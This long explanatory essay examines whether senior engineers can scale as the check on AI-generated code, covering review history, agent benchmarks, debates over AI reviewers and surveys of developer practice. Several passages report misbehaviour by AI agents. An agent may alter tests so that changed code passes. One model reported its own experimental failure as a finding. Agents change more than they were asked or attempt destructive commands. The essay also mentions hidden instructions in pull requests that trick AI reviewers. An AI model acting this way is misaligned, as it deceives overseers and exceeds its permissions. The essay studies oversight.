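# Senior engineers as the main safeguard for AI-generated software, and whether their oversight scales

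## How software changes are checked, and where the senior engineer stands

In code review, someone other than the author reads and questions a change to a program, usually before it joins the team's shared code. Code review has been the main human check on software quality since the 1970s. For most of that time people also wrote the changes, but coding agents now write many of them. A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs commands and tests, and works through a task in many steps. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, describes it as a language model running in a loop, where it uses a tool, takes in the result and tries again until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition.

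The usual protection against an agent's mistakes is a senior engineer, meaning one the company trusts to judge changes alone. This person directs the work, checks the result and is responsible for it. Researchers measure seniority by job title, years of experience or knowledge of the particular code, and these do not always identify the same people.

### One change, from request to live service

In an invented example, a web shop's marketing manager asks for ten per cent off every order of €100 or more. Someone turns the request into a specification, a written statement of what the software should do. The rule leaves open whether the delivery charge counts towards the €100, and whether a customer who returns half the order keeps the discount. A senior engineer who has dealt with refunds will ask about these cases. The same engineer can also object to the whole idea, perhaps because the shop's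 voucher system already does the job. According to the engineer Osmani (2026) in *Agentic Code Review*, the work that stays with people includes deciding whether a change is the right one to build and what the software should do in cases nobody wrote down.

Suppose the team decides that only the goods count. The agent reads the existing code and proposes a plan that lists the files it will edit and the tests it will add. A senior engineer can reject the plan before the agent writes any code. For instance, if the plan puts the rule only in the checkout page, the invoices will show a different price because the shop calculates them elsewhere. The engineer can correct this during planning with one sentence of instruction, but after release the team would have to repair invoices.

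The agent then starts work and, depending on its settings, may pause for action approval, a person's permission to do something such as run a command or read a file. The engineer can refuse a command that would alter the live customer database, or stop the agent and start again with better instructions. Action approval limits what the agent can do but doesn't ensure that the discount is right.

When the agent finishes, it submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code for someone to check before it is accepted. The reviewer sees a diff, which shows the lines the change adds, removes or alters. A senior engineer can decline to read a poorly prepared pull request. Osmani recommends asking for a statement of purpose, a diff of readable size, the test output and proof that the code has run.

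Automated tests come next and usually start on their own. Each test runs the code on a known case and compares the answer with the expected one. One test checks that a €120 order with free delivery comes to €108, and another that a €99.99 order with free delivery gets no discount. Both pass, but the code is wrong because the agent compared €100 with the "order total", which in this shop includes delivery. A customer with €96 of goods and a €5 delivery charge reaches €101 and gets €10.10 off. Neither test includes a delivery charge, so neither can expose the fault. A senior engineer can insist on a test that does and block the change until it passes. The tests need checking too. Osmani warns that an agent may change what the code does and then "fix" the test to match, and advises people to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to code.

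In review, someone who remembers what "order total" contains will see the fault in a single line, but anyone else will see a sensible name and a correct comparison. The reviewer can ask for changes, reject the pull request or approve it. An AI reviewer, a system that examines the pull request and reports problems, may have gone over it first. Researchers who study company records call a human review substantive if it includes at least one written comment, and call an approval without any comment a silent approval. The records don't show whether a silent approval followed a careful reading or no reading at all. A team's review coverage is the share of its pull requests that receive at least one review of a given kind, so a team that approves everything but rarely comments will have high coverage if silent approvals count and low coverage if only substantive reviews do.

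Merging a pull request adds its changes to the shared code. Many teams require an approval before merging, and some companies also require a senior engineer to approve a change before it goes live, a rule called senior sign-off. The team then releases the code to customers, often to a small share of them at first, so that an engineer can stop the rollout if something looks wrong.

From then on the team monitors the service. If the delivery mistake has come this far, it is an escaped fault, meaning it has passed every check and reached the software in use. The first sign might be that discounts cost more than forecast. Good sales could equally explain that, so somebody who knows the system has to work out the cause. The team may then revert the change, which means making a later change that undoes it. A revert stops further losses within minutes but doesn't recover the money already given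 away. Researchers often count reverts as a rough sign of faulty changes, but the count would miss this fault if the team corrected the line in a new pull request instead.

A senior engineer can thus intervene at every stage, but most of the formal power to refuse a change applies at review and merge, after the agent has done the work and the easiest time to correct it has passed.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

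In the early decades of computing, a programmer who wanted a second opinion asked whoever was nearby. Michael Fagan formalized the practice at IBM in 1976. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the history from there. Fagan's inspection had five steps (overview, preparation, inspection meeting, rework and follow-up) and four roles: the program's designer, the coder, the tester, and a moderator to lead the process. Nothing passed until someone had verified the corrections. Fagan reported that in some cases inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing began, though the gains varied from place to place. Monperrus puts the time this took at up to 3% of a project's total effort.

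During the 1990s, researchers began to doubt that inspection meetings were worth holding. Votta found that people discovered most defects while preparing alone. Johnson and Tjahjono compared inspections with and without meetings and saw no significant difference in the defects found. Meanwhile, open-source projects such as Linux and Apache, whose contributors lived too far apart to meet, reviewed changes by email. Google built an internal review tool, Mondrian, in 2006. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, launched in 2008 and made the pull request popular. Reviewers could now comment on single lines when it suited them. Automated tests began to run before a person reviewed the change. In one study that Kamalı and colleagues cite, more than 90% of the GitHub projects examined had set up a service to build and test changes automatically.

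Modern code review kept the approval before merge from Fagan's process but mostly dropped the moderator, the checklist and the fixed preparation time. Each reviewer now decides alone how closely to look, which matters a good deal once more changes are waiting for review.

### What review is for

A survey at Microsoft by Bacchelli and Bird and a study at Google by Sadowski and colleagues shaped the accepted account of why teams review code. Monperrus draws four goals from them: finding defects, enforcing style and conventions, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. Enforcing shared conventions helps maintainability because it makes code easier for the next person to change.

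Code reviewers provide other benefits more reliably than they find faults, although most people think of fault-finding first. Bacchelli and Bird, studying Microsoft, found that most review comments were small improvements, style corrections and questions about intent. Czerwonka and colleagues, also studying Microsoft, concluded that reviews there seldom caught deep logic errors and were more useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. These findings concern code written by people, so review was already unreliable at catching serious faults before companies applied it to agents' work. Any fair test of review as a safeguard for agents has to start from that baseline.

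Review also assigns responsibility, which is not one of the four goals. The person who approves a change puts their name to it and can later explain it or respond when it fails. Osmani lists accountability first among the things that do not transfer to a model. Even Monperrus, who argues that agents should replace mandatory human review for routine changes, keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable.

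For decades, nobody had to plan for review to keep up with writing because, as Osmani explains, a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior engineer could write it. Writing was the slow and expensive part, which kept the review queue short. The team also incidentally learned how the system fitted together by reading one another's diffs. An agent can now produce a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before.

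A human author has usually weighed some alternatives and can explain the choice, so the reviewer can check that reasoning. Agents often produce reasoning as they work too, but Osmani points out that the tools usually discard it once the diff is ready. The reviewer then also has to reconstruct the purpose of the change before judging it. In the web shop, the reviewer would have spotted the fault if the agent had noted that it took "order total" to mean goods only. Osmani considers the missing reasoning a fixable tooling problem and suggests attaching a log of the agent's decisions to the pull request.

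### How much work agents now complete

According to reports from late 2026, AI agents can finish enough work by themselves to give people more code to review, and they make enough mistakes that this slow review still matters.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, measures how its own researchers use coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) appeared on 18 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) sets out its main figures:

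| Estimated time the task would take a person | Completed without human intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates differ widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise since March doesn't by itself show that the agents improved. The rates are also OpenAI's estimates of its own product's performance.

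An earlier instalment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band over the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. By mid-August the research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. An agent can work for hours and produce little to review, but a researcher in that position is still directing and judging more work than one person could do. People there still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

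In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that work at this level still fails the task, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every such piece of work from a person, and someone has to find and fix each mistake. Reviewers should worry about mistakes like one made by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work in, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

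A November round with newer models had the same result. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Much of Epoch's work is research, writing and design, so the test is better evidence about judgement than about routine programming. The models did better on clearly defined work, including coding, and Epoch has already handed over one task to AI, making basic charts.

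METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, found a similar split. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of the length of tasks agents can complete, based on how long human testers need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

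In the web shop, an agent will probably get right anything an automated test can check, such as the calculation of ten per cent. It is more likely to misunderstand what "order" means, and catching that mistake depends on a person's knowledge of the shop.

### Volume, detection and supply

Whether senior oversight "scales" is really three questions, and a company can do well on one of them while failing another.

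Developers at large organisations already spent 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on review, according to a figure Monperrus takes from the Google study. If pull requests doubled while the number of developers and the review time per change stayed the same, that share would rise to 20 to 30 per cent. A team can tell whether it is keeping up with the number of changes by tracking how long they wait for review and what proportion are reviewed.

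The most direct way to test whether reviewers still find faults is to give them code with known faults and count how many they catch. Counting reverts and faults that get past review gives a cruder indication from real work. Waiting times don't measure detection, because a team can clear any queue by approving changes without comment.

Oversight depends on the future **supply** of people with the skill to review changes. The engineer who knew what "order total" contained learned it by working on the shop's code and reading other people's changes to it. Kamalı and colleagues warn that companies may adopt AI faster than their developers learn to review and debug. A company could review all its changes and catch the faults this year with the senior engineers it has, without training anyone to replace them.

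## The arguments for and against relying on experienced engineers

Engineers who want an experienced person to approve agents' changes seldom set out their whole argument in one place, but their essays together supply five premises:

1. Coding agents make mistakes that look like correct code.
2. Recognising these mistakes takes knowledge of the system, its users and its past failures.
3. Experienced engineers have that knowledge.
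4. Someone must answer for each change, and a machine can't.
5. No other check covers the same ground.

Supporters of relying on experienced engineers conclude that one should judge an agent's change before it reaches customers. Evidence could disprove every premise of their argument except the one about who must answer for a change, which rests on law and on opinions about how companies should work.

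### The case for human judgement

Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, considers AI good at drafting features but weak on logic, security and unusual cases. Simon Willison, a programmer with 25 years' experience who now works with agents, explains why such mistakes are hard to notice in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026). Programmers used to recognise a careful project by its long history of changes, clear documentation and thorough tests. Willison can now produce all of these in half an hour, and even in his own projects he can't tell by looking whether the result is as good as careful work. A neat appearance is therefore poor evidence that code is right, but that doesn't establish how often agents' code is wrong. If faults were rare and easy to fix, reading every change would waste time even though nobody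 could spot the bad ones at a glance.

Osmani expects human approval to concentrate on what AI misses, such as the company's plans and institutional context. Crosley, in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, emphasizes the specification, because an agent works towards the one it is given, and a person has to write it and take responsibility for it. The argument for relying on experienced engineers is stronger when more of the relevant knowledge is unwritten. In the web shop, an agent could discover that "order total" includes delivery by reading the code that calculates it. But it couldn't read about last year's refund dispute if the company settled it by phone and kept no record. If the company records such decisions, its agents can use them, and it has less reason to rely on engineers who remember them.

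Willison still relies on his experience when he directs agents. In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* (2025), he names two skills that distinguish a senior engineer: finding the unusual cases in which a program breaks, and good taste in tests. These skills are general, so an engineer who has had them for twenty years but joined the shop last month may know less about its refunds than a junior colleague who has always handled them. People also don't always use the knowledge they have. Willison admits that he no longer reads every line his agents write, even for software in live use, and he worries that each correct result makes him more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment.

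AI reviewers are the obvious alternative to a human check. Osmani uses them and thinks they catch real faults, but he expects separate models that write, review and judge the same code to overlook many of the same things, especially if they come from the same model family. He also finds that models rarely point out a requirement that nobody thought to write down.

Greiler argues in *From Peer Review to Self-Review* that a developer who checks an agent's work while directing it is not an independent reviewer, because they framed the task, shared in the decisions, and must then judge whether their own assumptions were sound. Experience doesn't restore that independence. If Greiler is right, a senior engineer who directs an agent needs a second engineer to review the outcome, which increases the demand for people who are already scarce.

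Few of these writers ask an experienced engineer to read everything. Osmani once advised people to review every line of generated code, but he withdrew that advice in *The Code Nobody Reads* (September 2026). He now thinks every change needs some review, most of which an agent may do, and a person who owns the decision to ship it. The technical publisher O'Reilly recommends reading every line of code that controls access, moves money, sets permissions or makes destructive changes to data, and inspecting only the design of less critical changes. To decide whether a change is critical, it also considers whether a fault could stop the service for more than 15 minutes and whether the team could undo the change without manual work. The premises support sorting changes by risk better than applying one rule to all of them, because human judgement is more valuable where a mistake could do more damage,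 but sorting requires someone to recognise the risk before anyone has read the code.

### Accountability as a reason for human approval

Willison thinks accountability is the human's job because nobody can hold a computer accountable. In *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)* (2026), he extends this idea to whole projects. A DRI, a term that apparently comes from Apple, is the person ultimately accountable for a project's success or failure. Willison thinks an agent should never be a DRI, and he cites a 1979 IBM training slide that ruled out management decisions by computers for the same reason.

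*Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026) gives a more practical argument. If faulty code loses millions of euros or kills someone, somebody will have to take the blame. The AI companies will probably say they never intended customers to use their models without human supervision, and the engineer's manager won't accept the blame either, so it will probably fall on the engineer.

These arguments support having a named person answer for each change. They don't show that this person must read the code, approve it just before the merge or be a senior engineer. For example, a head of product could take the blame for a faulty discount without being able to read the code behind it.

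People are also blamed after the damage is done, so accountability protects customers only if the prospect of blame makes someone more careful. Willison gives a reason to expect that it does. As a manager, he used other teams' software without reading their code, because a team that delivers bad software harms its own reputation. An AI agent has no reputation to lose. An experiment could test whether accountability also makes reviewers more careful by comparing those who must sign their approvals with those who stay anonymous.

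### Monperrus's case for ending mandatory review

Martin Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, wants companies to stop requiring human approval for most code changes. In a June 2026 paper that draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment, he argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost. He also argues that a company gets neither assurance nor speed if agents write the code but people must review it.

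Monperrus notes that a person looking for faults mostly reads the diff, while an agent can take in the whole file, the tests, the documentation and the history of every function the change touches. An agent can also write a fix, run the tests and work with the same care at any hour. He says agents can extend the style checks of automatic formatting tools to naming and documentation, and can pass on knowledge by writing explanations and summaries when code is merged. He admits that teams would lose informal conversations, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for them. He also says that agents can keep a team aware of how the code is changing, but gives no separate argument for this.

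Monperrus argues that human review gives too little assurance about agents' code. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines whose errors a person can't see without running the tests or tracing how data moves through the program, so reviewers approve the change because it looks right and the tests pass. Review also delays changes, because more pull requests reach the same number of reviewers. He adds that as agents catch more faults, fewer remain for people to find, while an hour of a person's time costs as much as before. He believes mandatory review of routine changes already costs more than it is worth, but doesn't estimate the cost or the benefit.

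Monperrus proposes that a separate agent review each change, and that people step in when it reports uncertainty or when the change crosses a set level of risk. He would also keep human oversight for high-risk, architectural and regulated changes, and for cases where correctness depends on requirements that nobody has given to an agent. This last exception could be large. The web shop's discount, for example, looks routine, and the missing knowledge about delivery charges becomes apparent only when something goes wrong. Crosley similarly argues that Monperrus treats the central part of the work as a small set of special cases.

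Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may silently approve a fault where an unsure person would speak up. He proposes requiring several independent agents, perhaps built on different models, to agree unanimously, and training them to report honestly when they don't know. Suppose each of three AI reviewers misses 10% of faults and a single objection blocks the change. If their misses are independent, all three miss only one fault in a thousand. But if half of each reviewer's misses are faults that none of the models can detect, about 5% of all faults get through no matter how many similar reviewers the company adds. Each extra reviewer also raises false alarms of its own.

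He discusses shared blind spots mainly in security, where a model may miss the kind of vulnerability it tends to write. He proposes handing security approval to models that specialise in it. That may work for known types of vulnerability, but it won't help when every model misreads the same ambiguous request. He also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions in a pull request to trick an AI reviewer into approving it, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

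In *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection* (2026), John Allspaw of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs objects to how Monperrus reaches the conclusion that agents can replace the reviewer. Monperrus divides review into four functions and argues that agents can perform each one. Allspaw calls this the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a person's tasks one by one without changing the rest of the work. When an experienced engineer can't follow a diff, Allspaw counts the confusion as a finding, because the code is too complex, its structure is wrong or its purpose is unclear. A language model can process the code anyway, so it doesn't give this warning. The warning would matter less if agents did all the later maintenance, though engineers would still need to understand the code in an outage that agents couldn't fix.

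Monperrus argues more convincingly against human review than for replacing it with AI. People often miss deep faults, but that doesn't show that AI reviewers miss fewer faults or different ones. To support his claim that people approve agents' code with little scrutiny, he cites a 2015 study by Czerwonka and colleagues, which predates coding agents. The studies he cites to show that AI reviewers match trained people are from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence on whether current models do.

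A company needs to know how many faults a person would catch that AI reviewers had missed. For example, AI reviewers might catch 60 of 100 faulty changes, and people might catch 40. If all 40 are among the 60, human review adds nothing to detection, but if only 10 are, the two together catch 90.

The argument about speed is also inconclusive. If agents submit more than people can review, a company could limit what agents submit or reserve people's time for the riskiest changes.

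### What older research on automation predicts

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation can make the remaining human work harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed.

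People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Operators also stop checking a machine that has worked well for a long time. A traditional remedy was to make them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring every code reviewer to leave a comment could fail in the same way. If the computer decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors, the operator can't check its steps and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

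Taking over from an automated system is difficult because skills fade without use, and machines tend to fail in unusual conditions that demand more skill than normal ones. Operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not acquire. The same could happen in software if agents write the code that future senior engineers would have learned on.

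*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviewed later experiments. People became complacent, which roughly means they failed to check a machine closely enough, when other tasks competed for their attention. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't prevent it. A senior engineer who reviews agents' changes between other tasks is in much the same position, so seniority alone may offer little protection.

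Reviewing code differs from monitoring a control room in ways that help the reviewer. A diff doesn't change while someone reads it, and the reviewer can take an hour over it, run the code or ask for another test, so the half-hour limit on watching a display doesn't directly apply. Faults may also be far more common in agents' changes than failures are in an industrial plant, which would help keep reviewers alert. If the theory applies, reviewers should find a smaller share of the faults as agents make fewer of them. Approving agents' actions is more like monitoring a control room, since an agent may ask for permission dozens of times before it asks for something harmful.

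*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reported that the problems Bainbridge described persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable. It drew on published cases, which can't establish how common the problems are. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's analysis to AI agents that do office work while a person monitors them.

The theory also counts against Monperrus's alternative. If people step in only when an agent is uncertain or the risk is high, they'll handle the hardest cases with little recent practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or else giving them practice on a simulator. She also thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. Senior engineers could similarly stay in practice by regularly writing and debugging code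 themselves. A company would have to count that time as part of the cost of either arrangement.

### Review as a full-time job

Bainbridge described monitoring without the chance to practise as "very boring but very responsible". Marek Zaremba-Pike, head of backend at the photo-editing company Photoroom, makes a similar complaint about reviewing agents' work in the company's *Senior Claude Reviewer Is Not a Good Use of Engineering Talent*. A colleague had adopted "Senior Claude Reviewer", after Anthropic's model Claude, as a job title in the company chat. Zaremba-Pike expects many of the most talented and experienced engineers to leave the profession if their work becomes endlessly reading agents' diffs.

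He also thinks review comes too late. By the time a pull request exists, someone has already decided that the feature should exist, where it belongs and how far to stretch the current design. The reviewer can still refuse, but everyone wants the change merged. When engineers take the blame for work they didn't shape, the lessons of a failure don't reach anyone who can change the process.

Zaremba-Pike wants an engineer to decide, before the agent starts, whether the request is ready, which approach to take and what the agent must leave alone. The same engineer then reviews the result. He exempts tiny changes, prototypes and safe experiments. This arrangement gives the engineer more control, but Greiler's objection applies because the reviewer is no longer independent of the plan. A company that wants both control and independent review would need two people on its most important changes.

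Zaremba-Pike offers no figures on resignations. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on review, less than the older Google figure of 10 to 15%. People can dislike a task without quitting over it, so this finding supports the complaint about wasted talent more than the prediction of mass resignations. Monperrus uses the same dislike as a reason to give reviews to agents.

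Code review was also under strain before agents arrived. Beck recalls in *party of one for code review* that he felt relieved when colleagues waved his changes through, and uneasy about whether anyone had looked at them. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026), Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, responds to Houck's essay by suggesting that companies have been using review to solve the wrong problems.

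### What 3,100 practitioner texts reveal about the debate

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University looked beyond the best-known writers. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, filtered out those that weren't really about code review, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the claims in each text and supported every label with a quotation. The labelling used three viewpoints, one neutral, one focused on harm from AI and one on its benefits, to capture claims from both sides. The researchers then built, largely by hand, a map of causes and effects with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

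The researchers don't report what share of writers favour human review. They give 64 of the links in their map a single direction and mark three as contested. Writers disagree about whether fully automated review improves or harms code quality, and whether it improves or harms security. They also disagree about whether review rules make changes wait longer. The researchers suggest that both sides of this third dispute may be right, because a rule that sends only important changes to a person can shorten the wait, while a rule that covers every change lengthens it.

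The causes that practitioners name most often fit together as follows:

| Cause | Effect that practitioners describe |
|---|---|
| More changes than reviewers have time for | They skim, and tiredness makes them less willing to do the job well |
| Code that looks polished | Reviewers lower their guard and approve faster |
| No author who can explain the purpose | Review takes longer and catches less, even with full effort |
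| Distrust of AI-written code | Reviewers read more closely, catch more and take longer |
| AI help with routine checks | Reviewers can attend to design, but may stop understanding the code line by line |
| Shallow review over a long period | Fewer people understand the code, which makes later reviews worse |

Most of these effects come from changes in how closely reviewers read and how skilled they are. Close reading builds skill, so a team that saves time by skimming may be less able to review properly later. Engineers may also disagree about agents because some teams used AI to make skilled reviewers faster, while others had so much more code to review that they began approving it with little scrutiny.

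Agarwal and colleagues turned to written opinion after struggling to interpret records from public projects on GitHub. The share of agents' merged pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 towards about 14%, the level for human-written ones, by early 2026. But in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written pull requests. Agents' changes receive more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Greiler's worry about self-review is therefore relevant to how researchers should count reviews, as well as to how teams should work.

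The texts record what people believe about review. Early adopters and companies that sell review tools wrote a disproportionate share of them, and AI may have written some. Agarwal and colleagues present their map as a set of claims to test, and a cause that many people name could have little effect.

### Findings that would count against each claim

Researchers can test several of the disputed claims by planting known faults in code or by following teams over time:

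| Claim | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system helps reviewers catch agents' mistakes | Equally senior engineers who are new to the code find just as many planted faults |
| AI reviewers can replace people for routine changes | People keep finding serious faults in routine changes that the AI reviewers approved |
| Human review can't keep up with agents | Output rises while waiting times and the depth of review hold steady |
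| Reliable agents make reviewers careless | Reviewers find the same share of planted faults when faults are rare as when they are common |
| Constant review drives experienced engineers away | Engineers with heavy review loads leave no more often than colleagues in similar jobs |

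## Surveys, interviews and usage records: what experienced engineers do when they oversee agents

Engineers who work with agents do much of their oversight before there is any finished code to read. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. Surveys and first-hand accounts add detail, and together they point to seven skills. Each has a place in the web shop's discount task:

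| Skill | In the discount task |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to delegate | Let the agent write the calculation, but settle the refund rule with the marketing manager |
| Splitting the work | Have the agent finish the price calculation before it touches the invoices |
| Writing requirements that someone can check | "€96 of goods plus €5 delivery gets no discount", instead of "ten per cent off large orders" |
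| Judging a plan | See that the list of files leaves out the invoices |
| Noticing a wrong turn early | Stop the agent when it starts rewriting the voucher system |
| Reading a diff for what is missing | Notice that no line deals with returned goods |
| Demanding proof | Ask for a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new |

Most of this evidence describes what engineers do and believe, so it can show that they use these skills but can rarely show that the skills prevent faults.

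### Choosing, splitting and planning the work

Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers use agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience, and half of the survey group had ten or more. The title of their paper, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), refers to "vibe coding", in which a person trusts the agent and pays no attention to the code.

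Survey respondents described which tasks they thought agents could and couldn't handle. A selection of the counts shows where they drew the line:

| Kind of task | Responses calling agents suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| High-level planning, such as the design of a whole system | 13 | 23 |
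| Fitting new code into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Business logic, or tasks that need knowledge of the field | 2 | 15 |

The web shop's discount is business logic, which hardly any of these developers would delegate to an agent, even though it is also the kind of small, simple change that nearly all of them would. An engineer who notices only that the change is small will delegate it without first deciding what "order" means. Agents have improved since these developers answered, and Huang and colleagues expected opinions on particular tasks to change.

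*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) uses public project records to compare what 390 core developers and 1,311 peripheral developers delegated to agents. It covers 9,427 pull requests that agents had produced by August 2025. Core developers were roughly the top fifth by the share of their project's pull requests they wrote or reviewed, so this measure of seniority reflects knowledge of the project more than years in the job. Tests and documentation made up 42.7% of the agents' work that core developers got accepted, while peripheral developers used agents about equally for bug fixes, new features, tests and documentation. Core developers may have kept the harder work for themselves, or their projects may just have had more missing tests and documentation.

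The developers whom Huang and colleagues watched gave agents very little to do at a time. Two had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median across the group was 1.8 steps per instruction. One developer, who wanted users to be able to score annotations from 1 to 4, specified the keys to press, where the score should appear on the screen and what should happen on saving. The developer then listed three steps and told the agent to do only the first. Anyone can check those requirements by running the program, but a request to "add ratings" would be much harder to check.

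All 11 participants who had something to design either wrote the plan themselves or revised one the agent had drafted. How closely they read the resulting code depended on how well they knew the field. Nine of the 13 participants, all working within their own expertise, reviewed every change. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent decide how to write the code and didn't necessarily read it. They watched its decisions and tried out the running program, and two of them refused to let the agent install outside software. The remaining participant wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the system worked.

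Capable professionals stopped reading closely when they didn't know the system, which supports the claim that oversight depends on such knowledge. But the group observed was small and knew researchers were watching, which probably encouraged careful work. The survey respondents came from a list of GitHub users who had shown an interest in AI projects, and only 6% of those contacted replied.

### Mistakes that experience exposed

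Birgitta Böckeler of Thoughtworks, who has more than 20 years of programming experience, described the corrections she made while using agents to change existing software. In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), she groups the agents' mistakes by how far the damage would have spread if she had missed them:

| Who would have paid for the mistake | Examples |
|---|---|
| Böckeler herself, before saving the change | Code that didn't work, or a wrong diagnosis of a problem |
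| Her team, within the current few weeks of work | Converting every part of a user interface at once, fixing a symptom, making the program harder to start, misunderstanding the request |
| Whoever changes the code months later | Repetitive tests, a second copy of something that already existed, far more code than the task needed |

One of the mistakes in the first group involved Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run. When a Docker build failed, the agent tried to fix it by changing the setting for the type of processor, but the cause was a folder of third-party code already built for a different processor. Böckeler had seen this problem many times and quickly redirected the agent. Someone without that experience would probably have found the cause eventually, because the build would have kept failing.

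When another Docker build ran out of memory, the agent raised the memory limit. Böckeler wanted to know why the build needed so much memory. A higher limit can make the error disappear, leaving no failing test or warning, and a colleague may later have to investigate the same problem without knowing about the change. Böckeler caught this through a habit of looking for causes, which she could have learned on any project.

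Spotting the third mistake required knowing how the program fitted together. One component could already get a certain value from a second, but the agent fetched the value from the second component and passed it to the first separately. The program still worked, but the unnecessary connection made its design harder to understand and easier to break. Böckeler says her experience mattered most for mistakes like this, which may take weeks or months to cause trouble.

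She also found that some mistakes, such as an agent misunderstanding a loosely worded request, took attention but no special skill to catch. A less experienced colleague could have caught these. However, she expects new developers to learn about many of the team-level problems by causing them, as she did.

Böckeler didn't count the mistakes she missed or compare herself with a junior engineer, so her cases show how experience can help but not how often it does. The agents were also early-2025 versions, but developers were still complaining about hard-to-maintain code in 2026. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents in August and September of that year. Of these, 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time, and 41% often saw agents build overcomplicated solutions.

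### When engineers step in

Developers mostly interrupt an agent because it has misunderstood what they want. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% had stepped in because the agent misread the task or went in the wrong direction, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who had corrected misunderstandings were more likely to want the agent to stop and ask when instructions were ambiguous.

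How much freedom developers gave an agent depended more on the developer than on the work. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate that freedom across 11 activities, from writing documentation to security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. If that holds inside a company, one engineer may closely supervise a risky task that another leaves almost unsupervised. The researchers therefore advise teams to agree on permissions for agents.

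Anthropic's usage records show that as people gain experience with its coding agent, Claude Code, they let it run without approval more often but also interrupt it more. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Interruptions rise from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic thinks new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

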